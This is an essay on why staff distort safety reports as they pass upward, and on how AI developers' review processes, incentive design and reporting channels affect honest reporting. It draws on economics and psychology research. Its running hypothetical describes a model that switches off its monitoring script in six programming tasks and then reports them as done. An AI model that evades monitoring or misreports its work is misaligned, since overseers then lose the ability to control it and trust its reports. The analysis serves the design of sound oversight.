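# Why Frightened Staff Misreport Problems Upward, and How AI Safety Review Can Get Honest Reports

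## The people between an AI model's faults and those who decide on its release

People at the top of a large organisation learn about its work mostly from other people's accounts. Someone on the spot notices a fault and tells a supervisor, who tells a manager, who writes two lines about it for a director. The supervisor and manager are intermediaries, people who receive information from those closer to the facts and pass a version of it on to those who decide. Any account sent upward, from a dashboard figure to a long safety assessment, is a status report. Many people suspect that status reports grow rosier on the way up when the bearer of bad news suffers for it. They suspect this most around punitive targets, which are goals that the responsible person loses money, standing, promotion or the job for missing.

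Developers of large AI models work this way too. They train a model, run tests called evaluations, usually have their own staff use it for a while, and then release it to the public. Safety review is when people judge the test results, either before the model moves to the next stage or while it is in service. The executives and directors who answer for the release decision do not run the tests, and few of them would have time to read the raw logs.

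### One finding on its way up

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at a large developer gives a new model 200 programming tasks while a script monitors it. In six of the tasks, the model switches the script off and then reports the task as done. The launch is nine days away, and the product manager has promised the executives that date.

The evaluator knows this result better than anyone else ever will, having seen the logs, noticed the odd wording of one prompt, and wondered whether that wording mattered. Safety staff "see risks before anyone else", as Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their October 2026 letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies after the company dismissed them. The team lead gets the result along with perhaps thirty others and reduces it to a line in a summary, changing "six of 200" to "3%" and leaving out the logs. The product manager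 reads the line mainly to learn whether it blocks the launch. Nobody has done anything wrong so far, since intermediaries are supposed to shorten what they pass on.

If the lead thinks the problem exceeds their authority, the next step is to escalate it to someone with more. At OpenAI, escalation leads to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff compile the test results for the panel in a Capabilities Report, along with "any noteworthy observations" that affect how to interpret them. A Safeguards Report covers the ways a deployment could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the remaining risk, and any notable limits of this information. The panel can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose others.

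The 2025 framework has formal thresholds for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It puts "Undermining Safeguards", which is roughly what the six runs show, among the research categories, for which OpenAI promised only to develop its threat models and measurements further. So whether the finding reaches the panel would probably depend on somebody judging it "noteworthy" enough for one of the two reports, and that person may well be a colleague of the people who want to launch.

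The panel only advises. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the panel, which has no power to "filibuster", and it appoints the panel's members for one-year terms that it may renew. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which sits above leadership, can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, urges OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the panel. That change would help warnings that have already reached the panel, but not those that the team lead left out.

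This structure was still in place in November 2026, when OpenAI described its current process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, oversees them. The rules may change soon, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* already referred to a next Preparedness Framework in August. OpenAI also argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing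 any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk, but OpenAI called this an aspiration for now.

The layer below the panel has been less stable. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are responsible for the separate subjects. This arrangement gives assessors better access to the facts because they work closer to the engineers, but it can also make honest reporting harder because they work closer to the people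 with a launch date to meet.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed in the 2025 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, a named person in charge of carrying out the policy. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, emphasizes Risk Reports, which set out the dangers of the company's models and its reasons for going ahead, and includes rules for redacting the reports and for outside review. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on the review that precedes internal use of a model and another in which Claude itself reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

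Some Risk Reports must go above management to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that elects part of Anthropic's board. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, both must approve a report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the risk the company adds to what already exists. Since April 2026 the Trust has also had a right to regular briefings, and Anthropic lets it request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The external review is probably more useful for getting honest information than the briefings, which are also status reports from the company.

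Most other developers publish less about who does what. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. They often could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic, at 75%, documented such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores are for written policies, and a company may do more or less than its policy states.

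### Outsiders, regulators and side doors

Outside assessors can shorten the chain, depending on whom they can talk to. An embedded assessor works inside an AI company with access close to that of staff. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for this role. The protocols provide for discussions with employees, so an assessor could in principle hear about the six runs directly from the evaluator.

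A regulator is normally the last to learn of a fault. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, lists several ways an incident can come to light, including automated monitoring, employee escalation, user complaints and the press. Staff then judge whether the event counts as an AI safety incident and how severe it is, notify the relevant teams, and look for the root cause. They also determine whether any law requires the company to tell the authorities. Several people have therefore already interpreted the event before an official reads about it. For European purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also has an oversight role.

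California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since the start of 2026, lets outsiders compare what developers report with what they committed to do. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. OpenAI's May framework provides for a risk tier in each of four categories, including loss of control, and the Midas Project said the company had published no tiers for the models it released afterwards. OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied, and pointed to its assessments under the Preparedness Framework. Whoever is right about the law, the watchdog could notice the gap only because OpenAI had announced beforehand what it would assess.

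Staff also have ways around the usual reporting chain. At OpenAI, any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the panel's recommendation, subject to limits for very sensitive material, and may raise concerns about breaches of the framework. Any employee may also propose an incident for public disclosure, 日本時事新聞 reported, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree. The evaluator in the invented case could therefore check whether the summary included the six runs. Whether employees dare to use these options depends on the company's rules for speaking up and how it treats people who do.

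Channels that bypass the reporting chain matter because small losses add up. Suppose a finding passes from the evaluator to the lead, the compiler of the report, the panel, the chief executive, and finally the board committee. If each of these five hand-offs has a 90% chance of keeping the essential point, independently of the others, the committee hears it with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Real hand-offs are hardly independent, since the same launch date puts pressure on several of these people at once, so the true figure could be much lower. It could also be higher if one alarmed reader goes back to the logs.

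### The shorter chain in a company that only uses AI

When a hospital, bank or city office buys an AI tool, reports of its faults pass through fewer people. Say a note-writing tool puts a drug into a patient's record that the patient has never taken. The nurse who spots the error tells the head of department, often with no safety panel in between. The head of department promised the hospital's management that the tool would save two hours a day, and so has the most to lose from the report.

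*Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (National Academies, 2025) records a 2024 workshop where speakers gave several reasons why such errors are not reported upward. David Bates of Harvard said that parts of medical safety work still depend on staff reporting problems spontaneously, and so reduce harm less than one would like. He also worried that people will watch AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. Amy Edmondson, also of Harvard, listed oppressive hierarchies, fear of seeming incompetent and fear of being seen as a negative person. Cristina Banks of Berkeley warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can lead them not to report accidents. Tara Behrend of Michigan State described students on an AI-based surgical training system who were so afraid of having their mistakes recorded that they performed unnaturally, which made the training less effective.

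These are experts' observations, and nobody at the workshop measured how often any of this happens. Even staff who are willing to speak up cannot report an error they don't recognise. New York City's chatbot for businesses gave wrong information about the law, and Aiha Nguyen of the research group Data & Society pointed out that the people it harmed would have had to know which law was at stake before they could complain.

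### Four ways to give a false picture

Misreporting means knowingly giving a false picture upward. It takes four forms, and the six runs can illustrate each of them:

- Invention: the lead writes that the team corrected the prompt, repeated all 200 tasks and saw no recurrence. Nobody repeated anything.
- Omission: the report goes to the reviewers without the test in it.
- Selection: the report gives a result from 500 easier tasks, in which the model had no monitor to switch off and behaved perfectly. Every number in it is true.
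- Softening: the report mentions "rare tool-use irregularities under artificial conditions, mitigation in progress". A reader would need several follow-up questions to learn that the model had disabled its monitor.

A check that catches one form of misreporting may miss another. A back-check, an independent repeat of a sample of measurements, would probably expose the invented rerun. It would not detect selection, because the 500 easy tasks would come out clean again. Reviewers need a list of every test that staff planned and ran to detect omission and selection. Softening involves no false figures, so the best defence is to let reviewers read the logs or talk to the evaluator.

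### Bad news that goes missing for other reasons

Suppose the board never hears about the six runs. That alone is no evidence that anyone hid them.

The grading script may have checked only the finished code and marked all 200 tasks as clean, in which case the lead reported zero in good faith. The remedy for an honest error like this is a better test or a second grader. Punishing the lead would probably backfire, since the next person to find a mistake in an old report would hesitate to admit it. To avoid this, a just culture excuses honest errors while still punishing recklessness and deliberate concealment.

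Or the lead knew about the six runs but sincerely believed that a strange prompt had caused them and that the next round of training would fix the problem. Protecting people who report problems does little about this, because the lead sees no problem to report. Rules that don't rely on a hopeful person's judgement help more. OpenAI, for example, says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

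When the problem is overload, the six runs are in the report, but on page 31 of an appendix, and the reviewers have only an hour. The remedy is to sort problems by severity and shorten reports. A campaign for more reporting could make the overload worse.

Finally, a warning may arrive in full and change nothing. TNW noted that a central risk team may end up filing warnings away without anyone acting on them. The remedy then lies with the decision-makers, in settling who can stop a launch and who has to give reasons for going ahead. Staff who have seen two warnings ignored may not bother with a third, and managers can easily mistake their silence for fear.

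All of these look the same to the board. They differ in what the intermediary knew and why the intermediary acted, and both are hard to establish afterwards. Until someone does, a false report does not show that fear was the cause. Which remedies are worth trying also depends on the cause. If it is fear, the natural remedies make reporting safer for the person who does it. One is no-fault reporting, a promise not to punish anyone for a problem that they report promptly, with stated exceptions. Another is a ban on retaliation, which is punishment for having reported. Such protections may matter most for near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, because they leave no victim to complain and are easy to keep quiet about.

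That leaves the questions of whether fear of punishment causes misreporting and what makes honest reporting more likely. They need separate evidence, because a yes to the first does not settle the second. Without the threat of punishment, the lead might still want the launch bonus or not want to be the negative person in the room. A protected channel might also bring in reports from people who were never afraid but had not known whom to tell.

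## Theory: when concealing a fault pays the person who reports it

Economists and political scientists have built models of dishonest reporting since the 1960s, and a simple comparison of costs underlies much of this work. Take the team lead from the invented case, who knows that the model switched off its monitor in six runs. Reporting this costs the lead T, the penalty for the missed target, which might be a bonus or a promotion. Concealing it costs nothing if nobody finds out. If somebody does, the lead pays T after all, plus an extra penalty L for having lied. With q as the chance of discovery, the expected cost of concealment is q(T + L), so concealment pays when

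q(T + L) < T, which is the same as q < T/(T + L).

The fraction on the right is a threshold. If the probability of discovery is below it, a lead who cares only about these penalties will hide the runs. The figures below are invented for illustration and use arbitrary units.

| Penalty for the miss (T) | Extra penalty for lying (L) | Concealment pays if the chance of discovery is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
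| 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 9% |
| 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 2 | 90 | 2% |
| 100 | 20 | 83% |

Here, cutting the penalty for the miss by 8 units discourages concealment about as much as adding 70 units to the penalty for lying. Only the ratio of L to T matters, so dividing T by five has the same effect as multiplying L by five. If lying carries no extra penalty, the reporter gains by concealing the miss whenever discovery is less than certain. The reporter never gains by concealing a miss that carries no penalty, however small the chance of discovery.

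### After the first lie

Suppose the lead hides the runs in March and has second thoughts in April. The false report is already on file, so a lead who confesses now is certain to lose T + L. A lead who keeps quiet expects to lose q(T + L), which is less for any q below 1. With T = 10 and L = 20, even a lead who thinks discovery is 90% likely expects to lose 27 by staying silent and 30 by confessing. This is why people who have concealed something rarely confess, at least when confessing doesn't reduce the penalty. If the company waived L for those who come forward, the lead would face the original choice again, and would confess if the chance of discovery was above a third.

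A project lead can easily fall into this trap, because each status report has to agree with the last. Suppose each false report carries a 10% chance of discovery. A lead who considers only the next report sees a 10% risk, well below the 33% threshold, and starts concealing the problem. Over four reports, the chance of discovery rises to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, so the lead would have done slightly better by being honest in March.

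### What four people do to one warning

Everyone between the evaluator and the board faces a version of the same choice, and the losses multiply as in the earlier example of five hand-offs. If each of four people passes a warning on with probability 0.7, it reaches the top only 24% of the time, even though each person is honest more often than not. These numbers are also invented. Good news is not lost this way. If 20 of 100 projects have a serious fault, the executives hear about roughly five of them and see 95 projects that look healthy, about 15 of which have serious faults.

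Some of this loss happens without any bad motive. The economist Oliver Williamson based a 1967 theory of firm size on it. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes his theory at length and extends it. Williamson drew on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, in which people passed a story or a picture along a chain. After eighteen people had redrawn an owl, each copying the previous person's drawing, it was recognisably a cat. People who retold stories were often quite satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

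Williamson called the result control loss. If each subordinate fulfils a fraction α of their superior's intentions, the fraction fulfilled at the bottom of a hierarchy of n levels is αⁿ⁻¹. He applied this to information going up as well as orders going down, and thought it limits how large a firm can usefully grow.

Other economists disputed this. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that errors add up only in proportion to the length of the chain, and that monitoring can correct them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy cannot be more faithful than its original. That is true of copies, but a manager who doubts a summary can go back to the logs. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that layers put no limit on a firm's size if employees cannot tell when someone is checking them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think this needs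 "brave additional assumptions" and cite a mathematical refutation. Even so, surprise checks should help, since they raise q for everyone in the chain.

Gordon Tullock, who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, made a similar suggestion in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965). According to an Econlib essay by Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson, he called the garbling of messages "whispering down the lane" and expected errors to grow exponentially with the number of people and the complexity of the message. He thought that reviewing subordinates' work at random and without warning was a cheap form of supervision. He also objected, according to Mises Wire, that defenders of hierarchy assume each rank picks out the most important facts for the rank above, but never ask whether officials have an incentive to pass on the best summary.

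The economist Anthony Downs wrote in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964) that officials "inevitably distort information" on its way up. Under many common conditions, he thought, the distortions accumulate with each level instead of cancelling out. People at the top may end up with a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Downs therefore defended duplicate channels and ways of bypassing the middle ranks, although they look inefficient, because leaders need them to see how much the official channel distorts. The paper is a short preview of his book *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). It presents these claims as hypotheses and omits the explanations for lack of space, so it is better as a list of things to test than as evidence.

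Fewer layers are not always better, because each manager then has more people to listen to. If each manager handles ten people, a hundred workers need three levels, counting the workers themselves. If each handles five, they need four levels, but every manager has twice as much time per person and probably understands more of what each one says. A larger organisation also collects more information. A later Econlib post on experts in bureaucracies concludes that there must be some best size, where the extra information just makes up for what gets lost on the way, but does not try to calculate it.

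### Reports too vague to be false

Nobody in these chains reads a report sceptically, but real executives know that a product manager wants to launch, and they discount what they hear. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled this situation as what game theorists call cheap talk, in which one person knows the facts, another decides, and sending a message, true or false, carries no penalty in itself. They showed that the informed person reveals only which range the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem held.

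Suppose, for example, that a model's safety is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. Reviewers want to match their decision to the true number, while the lead wants them to act as if it were 0.1 higher. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the decision and the number it wants. Precise reports can't work, because a lead with a model at 0.5 would claim 0.6, the reviewers would subtract 0.1, the lead would then claim 0.7, and so on.

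The lead can send at most two distinct messages, something like "worrying" for models below 0.3 and "fine" for those above. Reviewers respond to the midpoint of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. The cutoff is 0.3 because a lead whose model is at exactly 0.3 would like reviewers to act on 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints. A model at 0.31 gets the same treatment as one at 0.99. If the lead's bias shrinks to 0.05, three messages become possible. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the reviewers learn nothing.

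In this invented example, the reviewers' estimates are right on average because they know what "fine" covers, but they know much less than the lead does. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that the person deciding does better as the two people's preferences become more alike. A lead whose bonus did not depend on the launch date could credibly tell the reviewers more.

Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, extended the analysis to chains in which every intermediary wants to influence the final decision. Their results hold only when nobody randomises between messages. In that case, intermediaries cannot make communication better than direct talk would be, and more bias in any one of them shrinks the set of possible outcomes. The order of the intermediaries makes no difference, so moving a launch-minded manager up or down the chain would not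 help, but replacing them with someone less biased could.

Intermediaries can even be useful when someone chooses them deliberately. In Migrow's *Designing Communication Hierarchies to Elicit Information*, a manager decides who talks to whom and in what order. The best arrangement groups employees with similar biases, and under simple conditions a single intermediary reports to the manager. In *Advice and Competence* (2025), a model of political leaders and their bureaucrats, more competent advisers give less informative advice in a wide class of cases.

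All this assumes that people can say anything they like. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts such models with an older approach, in which people can withhold facts but cannot fake them. Reviewers can then infer that a withheld result is probably bad. Suppose the evaluators ran a test scored from 0 to 100, and the reviewers know that they ran it. If the reviewers assume that a missing score is an average 50, every lead with more than 50 will show the score. A missing score then means something below 50, around 25 on average, so leads with more than 25 show theirs too, and this continues until only the very worst results stay hidden. The argument fails if reviewers don't know that the test took place, because a missing score may then mean that there was nothing to show. The theory therefore supports giving reviewers a list of every planned test.

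### The engineer who covers for the worker

So far, the person hiding the fault has had something of their own to lose. Tirole (1985) showed that a supervisor with no target may hide faults too. His working paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, which he published in revised form in 1986, gives the example of a worker who makes parts, a production engineer who counts the faulty ones in a sample, and an owner who sees only the engineer's report. If the owner pays the engineer the same wage whatever the count, the engineer has no reason to lie, and the owner can safely base the worker's pay on the report.

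This stops working if the worker can do the engineer favours that the owner cannot see. Suppose the worker would lose 10 if the engineer reported faulty parts, and an engineer who hides them has a 10% chance of losing 30, an average loss of 3. If the worker gives up 5 to do the engineer a favour worth 5 in return for hiding them, both are better off. In Tirole's most extreme case, where the owner observes nothing else about quality, the engineer always underreports when it benefits the pair, so the owner gains nothing by hiring an engineer.

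The favours are usually not money, because payments would be too easy to prove. Tirole mentions workers who refrain from strikes and complaints, affection and respect between colleagues, and defence contractors who later hire the officials they dealt with. An auditor paid by the audited firm is in a similar position, as were Soviet factory managers and officials who covered for one another. Tirole's evidence is partly what he calls "casual empiricism" and partly older studies, such as Michel Crozier's of the French tobacco monopoly and a Paris accounting agency, where foremen mostly sided with their workers. This evidence makes collusion plausible, but we can't tell from it how common collusion is.

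I take the practical lesson to be about whom a no-fault rule should cover.

 If the lead is safe but the engineers below still lose by the report, the lead has a reason to protect them.

Time spent together makes such deals easier to keep. Tirole argued that higher ranks also tend to change jobs sooner than lower ones, so a supervisor usually has more to gain from loyalty to subordinates than to superiors. His remedies are to rotate supervisors, bring in outsiders such as auditors and consultants, and set impersonal rules that leave the supervisor little to decide. Each has drawbacks. Rotated supervisors have less time to learn about the work, consultants often see only part of it, and somebody has to watch the outsiders as well.

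Supervisors can also agree not to look. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added this possibility to Tirole's model by letting the worker reward the supervisor for not monitoring at all. They found that the owner can ignore the danger if monitoring is cheap and likely to turn something up. The danger is presumably more serious where tests are expensive and often inconclusive. If the supervisor never looks, there is also no hidden result for anyone to discover later.

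### Budgets that pay people to lie

The size of T often depends on how a company writes its bonus contracts. In *Paying People to Lie*, Jensen (2003) argued that nearly every large company rewards managers for lying about their budgets. When the company sets a target, managers understate what they can do. Their superiors expect this and demand too much, so nobody supplies the honest estimates the budget needs. Once the target is fixed, managers do whatever it takes to reach it. One heavy equipment maker shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands and completed them there at great expense to book the sales in the right quarter.

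Some of Jensen's cases are plain fraud. Managers at one firm shipped fruit baskets that weighed the same as the product and booked them as sales. At the Korean unit of the speech software company Lernout & Hauspie, investigators found that 70% of the nearly $160 million in sales the unit had reported over about ten months was fictitious. One executive there collected $25 million in bonuses tied to sales targets before losing the job.

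Jensen's remedy is to make pay rise in a straight line with sales, with no jump at the target. Suppose a manager gets $100,000 for selling 100 units and nothing for selling 99, and that lying carries an extra penalty of $200,000. For a manager who sold 99, T is $100,000, so concealment pays if the chance of discovery is below 33%. At a flat $1,000 per unit, the missing unit is worth only $1,000, and the threshold falls to about 0.5%. Jensen overstates the case in claiming that such pay leaves no incentive to lie. Inventing 20 units would still bring in $20,000, and would pay if the chance of discovery were below 9%.

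He concedes that evidence on the costs of target-based pay "is not extensive", and his suggestion that reforming such pay could sometimes raise productivity by 50 to 100% is a guess. His examples are also cases that came to light, so they can't show how often managers with similar contracts report honestly.

A contract can also keep a forecast and still reward honesty. NASA has published an explanation of one such bonus plan. A formula of this general kind might pay $2 for every unit forecast and $1 for every unit above the forecast, and deduct $3 for every unit below it. A manager who expects to sell 100 units earns $200 by forecasting 100, but only $190 by forecasting either 90 or 110. This works only if someone else counts the sales, so it doesn't help with a safety report whose author also supplies the result.

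### Why good results can go unreported too

Targets can also lead people to hide good news. If this year's result sets next year's target, doing well now makes the next target harder to meet. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described this practice as an almost universal feature of economic planning and modelled how an enterprise weighs today's reward against tougher targets later. The resulting tendency to hold back is called the ratchet effect. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied it where the firm knows more than the planner about what it can produce, which makes holding back possible.

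Suppose a team beats its target by 10 units, each worth 1 in bonus, and management then raises all later targets by half of the excess. The team gains 10 this year and loses 5 in each later year, so it breaks even after two more years and from the third is worse off than if it had only met its target. Similarly, a safety team that finishes a six-week review in three weeks may get only three weeks next time, even for a much harder model, so it has a reason to report that it needed all six.

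The effect is not inevitable. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects in laboratory experiments, but the effects nearly disappeared when there was competition in the labour market, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. The evidence on senior managers is harder to interpret. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020) showed that the tests used in earlier research can indicate a ratchet effect where there is none, and proposed a better test.

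### Would harsher penalties for lying be enough?

There are several reasons to doubt that a company can leave T alone and just punish lying harder. A higher L does help in the inequality, where raising it from 20 to 90 cuts the threshold from 33% to 10%. Without any penalty for lying, a no-fault promise would also have to remove the whole cost of a miss, which is rarely possible.

The extra penalty for lying, L, is limited because most employers can do no worse than dismiss someone and perhaps sue. If people already lose their jobs for missing the target, the employer can add little for the lie, and the chance of discovery needed to deter lying approaches 100%. If discovery is very unlikely, L has to be very large. With a penalty of 10 for missing the target (T) and a 2% chance of discovery, L must exceed 490.

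A higher L can also make discovery less likely. Several people usually know about a concealed fault, and those who kept quiet share the guilt, so a heavier penalty gives them more reason to keep one another's secret. Suppose the chance of discovery is 40% when L is 20. That is above the threshold of 33%, so the lead reports honestly. Management then raises L to 90, which lowers the threshold to 10%. But colleagues who might have talked now keep silent, and the chance of discovery drops to 5%, so the lead is better off lying. Only data could show whether a real penalty would have so large an effect, but the direction is plausible.

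Delay also makes concealment less risky for the lead. A fault hidden at launch may surface two years later, when the lead has another job and a successor has to explain it. If there is an even chance that the lead can no longer be held responsible by then, a 40% chance of discovery means only a 20% chance of being penalized. Rotating supervisors, as Tirole advises, makes this worse unless they remain responsible for their old reports after they move.

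Investigators also make mistakes. If there is a 5% risk that someone later takes an error in an honest report for a lie, the reporter's expected loss from honesty rises from T to T + 0.05L. With T = 10 and L = 90, the threshold rises from 10% to 14.5%, and no increase in L can push it below 5%. People may also respond to severe penalties by writing nothing definite, since it is hard to prove that a vague sentence was a lie.

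Lower penalties for the miss avoid most of these problems, and they work well with a firm penalty for lying. If the penalty for the miss (T) is 2 and the penalty for lying (L) is 20, checks that expose one concealment in ten are enough to make honesty the better choice. If T is 10, checks would have to expose more than one in three.

### Fear, loyalty and pride

People decide whether to report a fault without calculating q. A lead who dreads Thursday's meeting may put off the bad news without thinking about discovery, and a frightened person may hide something they could have reported without penalty. Others blurt out the truth because keeping a secret is miserable. The simple calculation also ignores the harm that a hidden fault does to other people, which some staff care about a great deal and others hardly at all.

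The model can include some of this. If lying itself causes discomfort c, concealment makes sense only when q(T + L) + c < T. With T = 10, L = 20 and c = 4, the threshold drops from 33% to 20%. A person for whom c is 10 or more never conceals, even when discovery is impossible. Kartik models this kind of reluctance formally in his work on lying costs. The size of c can't be derived from the algebra, nor can how quickly it shrinks in an office where everyone else makes results look slightly better than they are.

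Downs thought officials wanted power, income and security, but he also listed loyalty, pride in excellent work and the wish to serve the public among their goals. His "climbers" want promotion and his "conservers" want to keep what they have, so both have an obvious reason to hide a miss. "Advocates" are loyal to their organisation, judge fairly inside it and take its side against outsiders. An advocate might tell a colleague about the six runs in full and give an external assessor a much rosier account.

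Loyalty and pride can therefore lead someone either to report a fault or to conceal it. The lead may keep quiet out of loyalty to the team, or speak up out of loyalty to the people who will use the model. An engineer proud of careful work may refuse to sign a false figure, but may also find it unbearable to admit having missed the fault for a month.

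## Experiments on bad news, missed goals and honest auditing

People are slow to pass on bad news even when they have nothing to lose. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". An earlier study had suggested the same, but its participants may just have been worried about the impression they made. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser found that people were still reluctant in an experiment designed to exclude other explanations, such as how the recipient had treated the messenger before, or any obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message.

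Research on dishonesty has included fabricated data, so it helps that later experiments found the same reluctance using quite different methods. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders were more likely to return cards with good news than cards with bad news, though only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. The finders didn't know the recipient, so fear of punishment can hardly explain the difference. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, a 2017 experiment with 309 participants, people were most reluctant to share bad news, whether face to face, by text or by email. The pattern fitted a private fear of upsetting the recipient better than a wish to look good.

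A manager who abolished every penalty would therefore probably still hear bad news late. Any test of whether fear keeps staff silent has to account for how often they stay silent when they are not afraid.

### Eight words when the goal was nine

People also lie about missing a goal even when missing it doesn't reduce their pay. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 students seven letters and one minute to make as many words as they could in each of seven rounds. One group only had to do their best. A second had a goal of nine words per round, which the researchers set at the 90th percentile of a pilot group. Both groups got a flat $10. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they reached it.

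The students then checked their own words with a Scrabble dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made nine words. The experimenters left the room, nobody wrote down a name, and the third group paid themselves from an envelope of one-dollar bills. Each student got different letters in an extra round, so the researchers could later match each student's claims to their words without identifying anyone.

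| Group | Students | Overstated at least once | Claimed nine words after making eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do your best | 57 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 rounds (15%) |
| Goal without reward | 44 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 rounds (34%) |
| Goal with $2 per round | 53 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 rounds (48%) |

Some of these overstatements were probably honest miscounts, since a student with eight valid words may have counted a ninth that broke the rules. But carelessness should produce about as many understatements as overstatements. The first group made about as many of each, while overstatements clearly outnumbered understatements in both goal groups.

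The middle row is evidence against the simple concealment inequality, in which nobody gains by hiding a miss that carries no penalty. The students in that row faced no penalty, yet more than a fifth of them overstated their results. Schweitzer and colleagues think people dislike admitting failure and find claiming success rewarding in itself. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the difference between the first two groups only just passed a one-sided significance test (p = 0.048). The difference between the two goal groups was not significant, but with about 50 students in each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the money.

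Most students never overstated their results, and only one took money they hadn't claimed to earn, which was a single dollar. Students who lied in only some rounds averaged 7.5 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5.0 in the rounds they reported honestly. So people seem to lie most readily when the lie is small. A reviewer with little time should probably look first at results that only just pass.

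### What the messenger loses

People have some reason to hesitate before delivering bad news. In *Shooting the Messenger*, John, Blunden and Liu (2019) ran eleven experiments on how people judge someone who brings bad news they did not cause. In the first, which was preregistered, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether the participant won $2, and a colleague read it out. Participants who lost rated the colleague as less likeable than winners did.

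*“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes some of the other experiments. Participants who imagined getting a bad biopsy result disliked the nurse who told them, but not a second nurse who was there to book the next appointment. In another experiment, people tried to guess whether a newspaper headline would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong tended to think that the research assistant who told them so had wanted them to lose.

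A colleague who speaks up in a meeting therefore loses some of the goodwill that a silent one keeps. Recipients disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected, so an early hint of trouble may protect whoever delivers the final result. They disliked the messenger less when they knew that the messenger meant well. But participants were rating strangers, and John and colleagues did not test whether a boss who dislikes a messenger also promotes them less often or pays them less.

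### Imagined software projects

A series of role-play experiments included the reporter's job in the scenario. In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) studied what makes people report a failing software project, and varied how much damage would follow if they didn't. A later study by Keil and others examined organisational climate and information asymmetry, meaning what staff know that their managers don't. The studies' models explained 24% and 38% of the variation in people's willingness to report.

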